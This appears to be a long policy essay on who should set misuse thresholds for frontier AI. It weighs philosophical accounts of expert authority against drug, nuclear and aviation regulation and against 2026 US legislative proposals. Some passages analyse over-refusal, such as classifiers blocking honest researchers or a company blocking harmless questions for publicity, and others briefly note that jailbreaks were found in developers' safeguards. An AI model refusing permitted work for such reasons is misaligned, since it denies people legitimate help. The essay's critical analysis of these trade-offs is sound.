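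Goldman counts someone as partly independent if they start from another expert's reasons, look for ways those reasons could fail, and only then agree. On this view, the open letter that security experts signed in June looks weaker, because many signatories were probably relying on the same few accounts of Amazon's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's agreement that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold is stronger evidence. He used Anthropic's published results, but he also rejected another of the company's conclusions about the same model.

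Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a university that awards a degree is vouching that the holder has mastered what its examiners believe. Frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute both have strong credentials. But there is no established qualification in judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and a doctorate in machine learning is relevant mainly to measuring what a model can do.

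On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have picked better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company-sponsored study that avoided an unfavourable conclusion gave readers very little information, because 95% did so, whereas an unfavourable conclusion would have been striking.

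A developer's verdicts deserve similar treatment. When Anthropic finds that a model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, it reaches the conclusion that costs it least. OpenAI's announcement that it can't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra deserves more trust, because it commits the company to expensive precautions. But a company can also advertise a model by calling it dangerous, as critics accused Anthropic of doing with Mythos. Bias can also affect a whole field. Goldman points out that a research community competing for money may exaggerate the strength of its evidence, in which case asking more of its members won't help. Non-profit evaluators and government institutes have some reason to find dangers, since dangers justify their budgets.

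Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Most people today can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Misuse thresholds offer few chances to check a judgment this way. If a developer calls a model safe to release and no catastrophe follows, the developer may have been right or may have been lucky. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If someone initially thought the model was equally likely to carry no risk or a 1% annual risk, ten years without a catastrophe should raise their confidence that it carried none from 50% to only about 53%.

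Smaller predictions are easier to check. Anthropic warned that people would find narrow jailbreaks in Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers found one within days. Anthropic also ran cyber tests, mistakenly believing they had no internet access. Independent specialists make mistakes too, and those who made forecasts for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. If a developer published forecasts before each release, such as how many hours an expert would need to break its safeguards, the public would in time have a record to judge it by. That record would cover the model and its safeguards, but it couldn't show that the company was right about how much risk was worth taking, because no later event would prove that judgment correct.

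### From being right to being in charge

Even a developer with a perfect record would face the question that the political philosopher David Estlund puts to anyone who claims power based on knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. By authority he means a moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by command, and knowing what they should do doesn't confer it. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, and that expertise is a good reason for the patient to agree, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

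Estlund's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, states the mistake in two sentences: "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The case for developers has the same gap. Its premises are about who has knowledge and how fast that knowledge goes out of date, but its conclusion is about who should set thresholds, so it needs a further premise to connect them.

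Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for political authority. He proposes that power over people requires a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Believing that one's own race should rule others disqualifies a view, though Estlund leaves the full list of disqualifying features open. Being mistaken doesn't disqualify a view. Estlund argues that even if the pope has special knowledge of God's will, nobody may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has it.

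Developers have trouble meeting this requirement. A person needn't be crazy or vicious to doubt that a company will judge its own product fairly, and that doubt counts even if the company's judgment would be perfect. People who have never read a system card can object too, though a developer might call them unqualified, because ignorance of system cards is nothing like a wish to dominate others, and they would also bear the risk. The NSA's classified cyber threshold has a similar problem, because a reasonable person may decline to trust a standard that almost nobody can read.

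Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts would. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed and accepted that some bosses are legitimate, but denied that knowing best makes them legitimate. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if accurate, is a more satisfactory reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy.

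Caplan's complaint about majorities has some force. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people partly because the procedure tends to produce better decisions than chance, and not only because it is fair. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a coin flip would serve as well as an election and cost much less. He compares democratic procedure to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a convict he believes is innocent, because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials good enough at finding the truth that their verdicts bind people even when they are wrong.

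So Estlund's view does not justify a legislature in setting a threshold without consulting anyone who understands the models, because it requires a procedure that people can recognise as reasonably good at finding the right answer. Congress passed the laws behind Lutnick's order, but those laws left the threshold to him. The order also lacked things that give a trial much of its authority, such as evidence that others can examine and a stated standard.

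### When following someone else helps

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tied authority more directly to knowledge. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. His "normal justification thesis" holds that someone normally has authority over you if you would better comply with the reasons that already apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by working those reasons out yourself. For example, a walker crossing a glacier already has good reason to avoid crevasses, and will avoid more of them by obeying the guide. Raz also held that directives should rest on the reasons that apply to the people who must follow them.

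He later added an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for yourself. For example, a matchmaker might choose your spouse better than you would and still have no authority to choose.

On Raz's account, authority can vary from person to person. A developer's refusal line could have authority over a beginner who wants to test the security of an office network, since the beginner might do less damage by accepting it, but not over a professional who knows the network well and might do worse work as a result. This is one way to defend looser safeguards for vetted users.

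Applying the thesis to the judgments inside a threshold gives different answers for developers and states:

| | Would a developer pass? | Would a state agency pass? |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Mostly. Officials and customers would usually do better to accept its results than to guess | A well-equipped tester would, and might even pass with respect to a developer that had tested hastily |
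| How much uplift does it give an attacker? | Sometimes, with help from outside specialists. It fails for nuclear weapons | It passes for nuclear weapons, where Anthropic did better by using the government's list of warning signs. The answer is less clear for biology |
| How well do the safeguards hold? | Partly. It can see what its classifiers block, but outsiders keep finding jailbreaks it missed | The UK institute probably would, since it has broken the safeguards of every system it tested |
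| How much risk is acceptable? | No. It has no special skill here, and many of its reasons are its own | Not through expertise, though a legislature may have another kind of claim |

When a developer decides how much risk is acceptable, its reasons include its revenue, its reputation and its rivals' releases. These aren't reasons for a virologist, or for someone who would catch the virus. If a company blocked harmless questions mainly to avoid bad publicity, its threshold for refusing would fail Raz's requirement, however well it understood the model.

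The independence condition is harder to apply. No individual can choose how much pandemic risk to run, because much of the risk is shared. If the condition protects anyone's choice here, it protects a society's. The claim that the right answer matters more than who gives it when millions of lives are at stake assumes that someone has the expertise to find that answer. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. How much medical research to give up for protection against a rare catastrophe looks like one of those issues.

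Raz's account also gives a legislature an advantage unrelated to knowledge. A virus researcher knows that she isn't planning an attack, so she may see no point in a check on her own work. But nobody else can see her intentions, and a system of checks fails if everyone who feels sure of their own innocence can opt out. She therefore has a reason to accept the checks, provided that the system applies generally. A legislature can set up such a system for every company under its jurisdiction, but a single developer can't, because an attacker it turns away can try a competitor.

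A further condition connects Raz to Goldman. People must be able to know, in the sense of forming reliable beliefs, that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz's theory on this basis in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the condition is sound, the public's difficulty in judging developers limits the developers' authority as well as their credibility. The condition would also limit the NSA's authority, because the classified benchmark may be excellent, but a company that can't examine it has no good way of finding out.

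Other philosophers think Raz makes authority too easy to earn. Peter recounts Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz doesn't distinguish clearly enough between expertise and legitimate political authority. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions can't completely explain why they bind people. If these critics are right, a developer could pass Raz's test on every row of the table and still lack the right to decide.

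### Keeping incompetent people out

Jason Brennan, a defender of epistocracy (rule by the knowledgeable), argues for it without committing the expert/boss fallacy. He claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines a jury that pays no attention to a trial and then convicts the defendant. He argues that nobody should enforce the verdict, even if the defendant is guilty. He draws from this a "competence principle" that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people.

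Brennan applies the principle to elections and suggests requiring citizens to pass an exam before voting. Applied to AI, the principle is the best argument against letting the public and its representatives set thresholds. A legislator who doesn't understand what a capability test measures might block a useful tool for vaccine research or approve a dangerous model, and the people harmed couldn't have opted out.

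The competence principle doesn't give developers the right to set thresholds. Brennan agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good the diet, and says his principle leaves open who should be in charge, or whether anyone should. If Congress is unfit to set a threshold, that is a reason to keep the decision from Congress, but that alone doesn't justify giving it to Anthropic.

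One of Brennan's arguments for the principle also applies to developers, although he wrote the principle for decisions that people impose by force, and a company that releases a model forces nobody. He argues that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. In his example, a doctor prescribes a drug that a witch doctor chose by reading a pattern in alphabet soup. The doctor has done wrong even if the drug turns out to be the right one. People living with the risk of an attack could make the same complaint about a company that released a model after careless tests, even if nothing bad happened. A good general record would not excuse the company, just as a jury's care in earlier cases would not entitle it to convict someone after ignoring the evidence.

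Brennan considers an objection to his proposed voter exam, taken from Estlund, that the people who pass may share biases that outweigh the benefit of what they know. One such bias is easy to see with misuse thresholds, because many of the people who can properly test a frontier model work, or used to work, for a company that sells one. Brennan grants for the sake of argument that an exam would be unjust because reasonable people could object to it, but maintains that unrestricted voting is worse. He compares the exam to a minimum voting age, which also shuts out some competent people, and would try the exam in one American state first. He also admits that interest groups might fight to control it. Frontier developers would have a good chance of winning a fight over an AI exam, since examiners would depend on them for much of the material.

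*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's case doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy. But it also suggests that the procedure for choosing among options might affect which options are available. For AI misuse, this favours governments, because a developer can restrict only its own models. Attackers can switch models, so a clumsy rule that covered every developer might prevent more attacks than an ideal rule at one company.

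The comparison between voters and jurors is also weaker for AI than it looks. Courts can screen twelve jurors at little cost, while examining a whole electorate would be expensive and easy to abuse. Voters would also influence misuse thresholds only indirectly, by electing politicians who can appoint specialists. A state could satisfy the competence principle by hiring people like those at the UK AI Security Institute and listening to them, without taking away anyone's vote.

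### Citizens' aims and experts' means

Thomas Christiano, a defender of democracy, accepts much of Brennan's description of voters. Choosing effective policies takes much specialised knowledge, and most people already have full-time jobs. He proposes a division of labour in which ordinary citizens help choose the aims of policy, while scientists, politicians and people with local knowledge contribute what they know about how to pursue them (Christiano 2012, in *Deliberative Systems*). *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, summarises his view as citizens defining society's aims and legislators devising the means.

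For misuse thresholds, the public might decide that a catastrophe should count for ten times its cost in dollars, or that safeguards should avoid hindering medical research even if they hinder other work more. Developers and government testers would then work out which test results and safeguards served those aims. This division fits thresholds fairly well, because ability, uplift and the strength of safeguards are mostly questions about means, while acceptable risk is mostly a question about aims.

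Guido Pincione and Fernando Tesón, whom Christiano discusses, doubt that democracies can connect expert knowledge to public decisions. They argue that voters and politicians ignore the best available knowledge, and cite American support for minimum wages and trade barriers, which they think goes against the findings of economics. Christiano thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly, but accepts that they raise a real challenge, because the division of labour between citizens and experts works only if each group's work helps the other do its own properly.

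Because there is no official threshold, the UK AI Security Institute measures models partly against thresholds that AI companies set themselves. It therefore adopts the companies' aims, which the public had no part in choosing.

More fundamentally, thresholds mix aims with means, sometimes in a single choice. Developers measure uplift in biology against different baselines. The choice of baseline seems to belong to citizens because no experiment can show which one is correct, but its consequences depend on how much earlier models could already help a novice, which few citizens know. Deciding how much help counts as "significant" involves the same mixture. So does classifying borderline test results, because testers must consider which kind of error would be worse, a problem known as inductive risk.

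Experts can also influence people's aims by how they present the options. Citizens might reject a classifier if they heard that it would block 5% of honest researchers, but support the same classifier if they heard that it would stop 90% of attackers. A developer explaining the options to the public would often choose which figure to present first, and it would have a financial interest in what the public decided.

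Christiano's division can still work despite this problem if citizens get more than one explanation and can question the people giving them. It gives less support to a developer that asks the public for broad principles and then translates them into thresholds on its own, because the developer would make much of the decision about aims while translating them.

### A refusal is not a command

A developer has a simpler answer to Estlund, which is that refusing to help someone isn't governing them. When Claude declines to tell a researcher how to grow a virus, Anthropic isn't ordering her to do anything. She has no new duty, and can still ask a colleague, visit a library or try another company's model. Similarly, a hardware shop that won't sell fertiliser to a nervous stranger needs only a right to withhold its goods, which it has because it owns them.

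Ownership is a good defence of refusals, but it is separate from the argument from expertise because it doesn't depend on knowledge. A company that bought a model yesterday and had never tested it would have the same right to refuse as the company that built it.

Ownership also justifies only part of what a developer decides. A developer who chooses which requests a model refuses also chooses which it answers, and answering a malicious user endangers other people. A landowner may keep strangers out, but may not store explosives next to the neighbours' houses merely because he considers it safe. Property rights can therefore justify a refusal line stricter than the public requires, but not a looser one.

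Users at least agree to a developer's terms, which gives the company some practical authority over them, much as a patient's consent does for a doctor. The people who would die in a pandemic have agreed to nothing, and can't escape the risk by cancelling a subscription. Carmakers also put strangers at risk without asking them, but they have to meet safety standards that they don't set alone, and no single car can do as much harm as a pandemic.

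More refusals would not always benefit strangers either, because some of them will need the vaccine that a blocked researcher might have developed. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and on that view an answer that helps an attacker should weigh more heavily than a refusal that delays a vaccine. But the people waiting for the vaccine still lose something, and the company's property rights give them no reason to think it weighed their interests fairly.

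For the researcher, the comparison with a hardware shop holds only if there are other shops. Researchers have alternatives for much routine work, since several companies sell capable models and anyone can download Moonshot's. When only the best model will do, Anthropic's verification programmes help determine who can do the most advanced research. If developers also shared their classifiers, as Anthropic offered to do with its nuclear one, a request refused by one company could be refused by nearly all of them, which would be close to a ban.

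The law has long limited some owners' right to refuse customers. Under English common law, innkeepers had to accept travellers who could pay and behaved properly, partly because a traveller turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. Whether frontier models resemble inns depends on how good the alternatives are, and that changes with each release. Even if they do, a researcher isn't entitled to every answer. But she could reasonably ask the company to explain its refusal, treat similar applicants alike and let someone reconsider the decision.

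In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Seth Lazar argues that people who govern others through algorithms must justify who holds that power, how they use it, and what they use it for. A refusal line could serve an excellent purpose and still fall short of this standard because a company drew it in private and answered to nobody outside the company.

### When the state is less competent

Governments can't appeal to ownership, since they don't own the models. When Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence, he was issuing a command and needed practical authority to do so. Estlund would ask whether the order gave Anthropic a moral duty to comply, and whether officials were morally permitted to enforce it.

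States don't automatically do better than companies on Goldman's tests. Officials gave the public few arguments in June, and they too have interests, including gathering intelligence and promoting American technology abroad. Under Brennan's stricter principle, the order was unjust if nobody competent had examined the evidence before Lutnick signed it, even if the danger later proved real and the government employed suitable experts whom nobody had asked.

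Incompetence weakens a state's claim to decide, but the claim doesn't pass to whoever knows more. If a judge sleeps through a trial, the court should find another judge rather than let the best-informed lawyer pass sentence, particularly when one of the parties is paying that lawyer. If, as Eric Schmidt remarked, nobody in government could get AI regulation right, government would have a reason to hire better people or wait, but the companies would still not be impartial.

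A developer about to release a model must decide which requests the model will refuse, even if no public body has yet said what the public will accept. This responsibility comes with releasing the model, and the developer's knowledge helps it meet that responsibility. A passer-by who knows first aid should help an injured person until the ambulance arrives, but getting there first doesn't entitle her to send the paramedics away. Likewise, a developer that resisted outside testing, or lobbied against adequate funding for public testers, would undermine its own excuse for deciding alone, which is that nobody else can do the job.

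A state wouldn't have to know more than developers about everything before it could take over the decision. Estlund asks for a procedure that does better than chance and that reasonable people can accept. Brennan asks for more, but he too requires only that the decision-maker be competent, not the most knowledgeable. An agency could question a company's borderline choices, check its most important tests and explain its own conclusions even if it knew less about the model than the engineers who built it.

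Even a competent American agency would have only a limited claim to decide for people abroad. A pandemic that began with help from an American model would spread to other countries, as would the benefits of a vaccine. People in Nairobi and Seoul don't elect Congress or Anthropic's board. Democratic elections can help justify the US government's authority over American companies, but they don't show that Americans have the right to accept a risk for everyone else.

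## Ways to divide measuring, deciding and checking

An agency can decide whether a product is safe enough without knowing it as well as the company that makes it. Governments have worked this way for decades with medicines, nuclear reactors and airliners. Each case involves producing data, setting an acceptable level of risk, and checking the data against that level. Companies produce most of the data because they have the product, and governments set the level. In aviation, manufacturers also took over much of the checking, and the weaknesses of that arrangement contributed to two fatal crashes.

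### Drug approval

A drug company knows far more about its new drug than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, and the company pays for and runs the trials. But before testing the drug on people, it must send the FDA its plans and give the agency 30 days to object. Before the final trials, the two can agree in writing on which result will count as success.

Since 1962, Congress has required a company to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, as well as to show that it is safe. The FDA applies this standard to each drug by weighing benefits against harms, so it accepts much worse side effects from a cancer treatment than from a headache pill. To check the company's work, the FDA obtains data on individual patients, which its statisticians can reanalyze, and sends inspectors to trial sites. The company can't sell the drug until the agency approves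 it.

Agreeing on the measure of success in advance would help with setting misuse thresholds. After seeing the score on its influence-campaign test, Anthropic decided the test was inconclusive, and outsiders couldn't tell what result would have changed its verdict on Mythos 5.2. A drug company that reinterpreted its trial this way would have to justify the change to an agency that already had the original plan.

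The FDA can still make bad or disputed decisions. In November 2020 it asked 11 outside advisers whether the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was good evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because it reduced deposits in the brain that might be linked to the disease. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer, Biogen.

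### Nuclear safety goals

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent several years deciding how safe a reactor should be. It published drafts, took public comments and adopted its safety goals in 1986. One goal was that a person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year.

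Nobody can directly measure a risk this small, so the NRC uses an indirect standard, that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Operators calculate how their plants compare. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each safety system fails. Suppose a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the main cooling system and its backup each fail one time in 100. An accident in which all three fail should happen once in 10 million years. But if one in ten failures of the main system also disables the backup, the accident becomes roughly ten times as likely.

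Such shared causes are easy to underestimate. In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. By the end of that year the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years and had five meltdowns, or one for every 2,900 years of operation. Many of those reactors had designs and regulators unlike the American ones, but the figure is a reason to distrust calculations that put the risk very low. The NRC checks operators' work with its own simplified models of each plant and keeps full-time inspectors at every site.

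The NRC's goals show how a regulator can turn a public judgment about acceptable risk into a limit engineers can use, but copying the number into AI policy would be unwise. A one-in-2-million annual risk of death from AI misuse for every American would allow about 170 expected deaths a year. A pandemic that killed a million Americans would fit within that limit if its annual probability was below about one in 6,000. People could reasonably find that too lax, because the goal gives no extra weight to a million deaths that happen at once. Developers also can't yet calculate the probability they would need to compare with the limit.

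### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also sets the acceptable level of risk itself. A failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer does the calculations, and the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check them on its behalf. The FAA has delegated checks in this way for decades, and flying became much safer over that time.

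Boeing's 737 MAX showed how it can fail. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Several inquiries followed, including one by an international panel of aviation regulators (2019) and one by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020). They found problems at every stage:

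- Boeing's rating of the danger assumed that pilots would correct an MCAS error within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew about this and did not tell the agency.
- Boeing later let MCAS move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The FAA knew too little about the software to judge it independently.
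- The FAA at first let Boeing handle 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91.
- A few dozen FAA staff, too few of them experienced engineers, oversaw about 1,500 authorised Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of those who replied reported undue pressure.

The FAA kept its legal power to refuse the aircraft, but its engineers no longer knew enough to see where the danger was. Congress tightened the law in December 2020, and it now requires the FAA to examine a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of a critical system.

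Threat models contain similar assumptions about people. A developer's judgment of a model's biological weapons risk may depend on an assumption about whether a novice could spot the model's mistakes, much as Boeing's rating depended on how quickly a pilot would react. If that assumption were wrong, an outside checker who accepted it could review every later step correctly and still approve a dangerous model.

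### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than drugs or aircraft. The FDA's standard review of a new drug takes about ten months once it has accepted the application, and the 737 MAX took about five years to certify. A ten-month review of Fable 5 that began at its launch in June 2026 would last until April 2027, but Anthropic had released two successors by November.

Some parts of a threshold go out of date faster than others. A new model can make a biology test useless in weeks, while the public's view of how much pandemic risk to accept may stay the same for years, although the benefits that justify the risk will change. The developers' argument about speed therefore applies mainly to the tests. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk at its usual pace and let a specialist agency revise the tests every few months.

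Measurement is a harder problem. Drug researchers can count recoveries and deaths, and aircraft engineers have records of part failures over millions of hours, but AI testers have no agreed way to turn a score into a probability of harm. In its policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young". The risk also comes from attackers, who, unlike faulty parts, respond to safeguards and will look for the weakest classifier. Once a model's weights are on thousands of computers, nobody can recall it the way the FDA can recall a drug.

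AI should be easier to supervise than drug trials or nuclear reactors in one respect. The United States has thousands of drug trials and more than 90 reactors but only about five frontier AI developers, so the government could afford to put inspectors in every developer.

### A survey of experts

Experts had firm views in 2024 about who should not set thresholds. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) from GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 people to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the other 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The survey scored each answer from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

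| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds?** | |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should verify whether a model has passed one?** | |
| Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
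| State bodies | 0.89 |
| Companies | 0.79 |

Of all 98 statements, "companies alone" scored lowest. The two highest-scoring statements were that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). The respondents were still willing to let companies do some of the verifying, so they seem to have objected less to companies measuring than to companies deciding.

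Respondents agreed less about how to justify a threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6, and respondents were neutral about basing limits on the risks people already accept in daily life. They tended to agree (0.82) that other industries' limits may not suit AI.

The statement about panels was easy to support because it left nobody out and did not say how a panel would settle a disagreement. Some participants warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. Only about 127 people answered the questions about who should set thresholds, and they answered before the first model triggered Anthropic's stricter protections. Schuett and colleagues also found that people in the private sector were less supportive of telling an independent body when a model passes a threshold (an average score of 0.5,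 against 1.33 for everyone else). The published averages could have come from groups as small as 12 and 33 people, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The idea that scored −0.03 was for governments to set outer limits and companies to set their own thresholds within them. Most American proposals of 2026 take some version of this approach, and none of the proposals below gives the decision to a panel.

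### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would leave most of the measuring to developers and most of the checking to private firms. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of company. The top tier covers companies that have annual revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each of these companies would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department and give that verifier access to unredacted records at any time.

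The bill defines the acceptable level too. A company's precautions have to be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the verifier judges whether they are. That judgment isn't purely technical, because the verifier would have to decide how much a catastrophe matters. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A verifier who thought a catastrophe should count for ten times its cost would put the harm at $100 billion and fail the same model. The summary gives no rule for choosing between these weightings.

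Read literally, the definition also requires fewer safeguards for a very useful model. The company in this example could refuse to spend $1 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk, because the benefits would still outweigh the harm. The experts surveyed in 2024 supported a stricter principle from other industries (0.90). For risks in the middle range, a company would keep adding safeguards until the cost of another was grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

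The bill's emergency powers are more carefully defined than the ones Howard Lutnick used in June. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the company could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify it. Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to give a reason for withdrawing Fable 5, and Anthropic could have contested it.

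Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, which creates an obvious conflict of interest, similar to the one Boeing's authorised employees had. The bill tries to limit this problem through licensing, penalties for misleading reports, and an annual study of whether verifiers are independent of the industry. It would also stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI.

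Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reported a month later, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to work on the bill in September and add rules about containing models. The bill had not become law by early December.

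A rival bill from the same week, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to a different department, Homeland Security. The department could order companies to act against dangerous systems after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The FRONTIER Act makes its own orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so the two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written.

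Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" in September. Developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could ask them for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft included a power to block models and would override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, each company chooses its own threshold, and officials or courts decide later whether it was reasonable. That suits a fast-moving technology, but it would give developers little guidance before release.

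### Government standards and government examiners

Other proposals would give more of the work to public officials. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned outline from November, would have NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used to decide how laboratories must contain different germs.

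Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and test whether safeguards match each model's level. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already work this way. The developer would still build the model and produce much of the data, but the government would decide what counts as dangerous and do the checking.

Bringing in intelligence and health agencies should improve judgments about uplift. The comparison with biosafety levels is less convincing, because a laboratory usually knows which germ it has and how dangerous it is before choosing safeguards, while AI testers have to discover the danger and may disagree about it. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. The UK AI Security Institute had to revise its December 2025 estimate of cyber progress after about the same length of time. Under the outline, examiners would also stay out of business decisions,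 but choosing how many harmless requests to block is both a business and a safety decision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has the most detailed plan for keeping expertise in government. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should have a real say in the standards, but argues that "input is different from authorship". Under the plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards and update them regularly. ARI's reason, given in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, is that those who might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them.

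ARI separates checking whether a company followed its own framework from checking whether that framework is good enough. Examiners can do the first against a fixed text, so government could eventually share that job with accredited private firms. The second is partly a question of policy, and ARI would never delegate it. To guard against what happened at the FAA, government would also always carry out some examinations itself in every risk area, so that its staff could repeat a private firm's work and notice mistakes.

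ARI thinks private firms may eventually have to help because there will be too many examinations for government staff to handle, not because those staff lack the skill. That assumes the government hires enough people to begin with. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including a loan, and would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it.

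Two other features could make the plan too rigid. Each new set of standards could change the technical requirements but could never reduce the public's margin of safety, so a regulator that mistakenly set the margin too wide would have trouble correcting it. Such a rule might have delayed Anthropic's loosening of its biology blocks in August. ARI's plan would also halt development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. In June this would have kept Fable 5 offline while Anthropic and the government argued. But an emergency order under the plan would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, so Lutnick would have had to show a judge his evidence within three days.

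Others have taken up the main demand of ARI's plan, though the plan is not a bill. On 16 September ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to have government rather than AI companies set binding safety standards. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation. They include mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

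### What the developers propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) states that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules for powerful AI. It also acknowledges that the US government has resources no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release.

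The developer would still make the final decision. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

A deadline stops an underfunded agency from holding up every new model, and publication would put pressure on a company that ignored a warning. But under the plan, the less money CAISI has, the less it can require of developers. In a critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that many of the testing methods and certified assessors it relies on don't exist yet. If Congress overrode state laws before building the federal system, there might be no working rules at either level in the meantime. The institute also suggests that because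 there are so few companies, government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry would.

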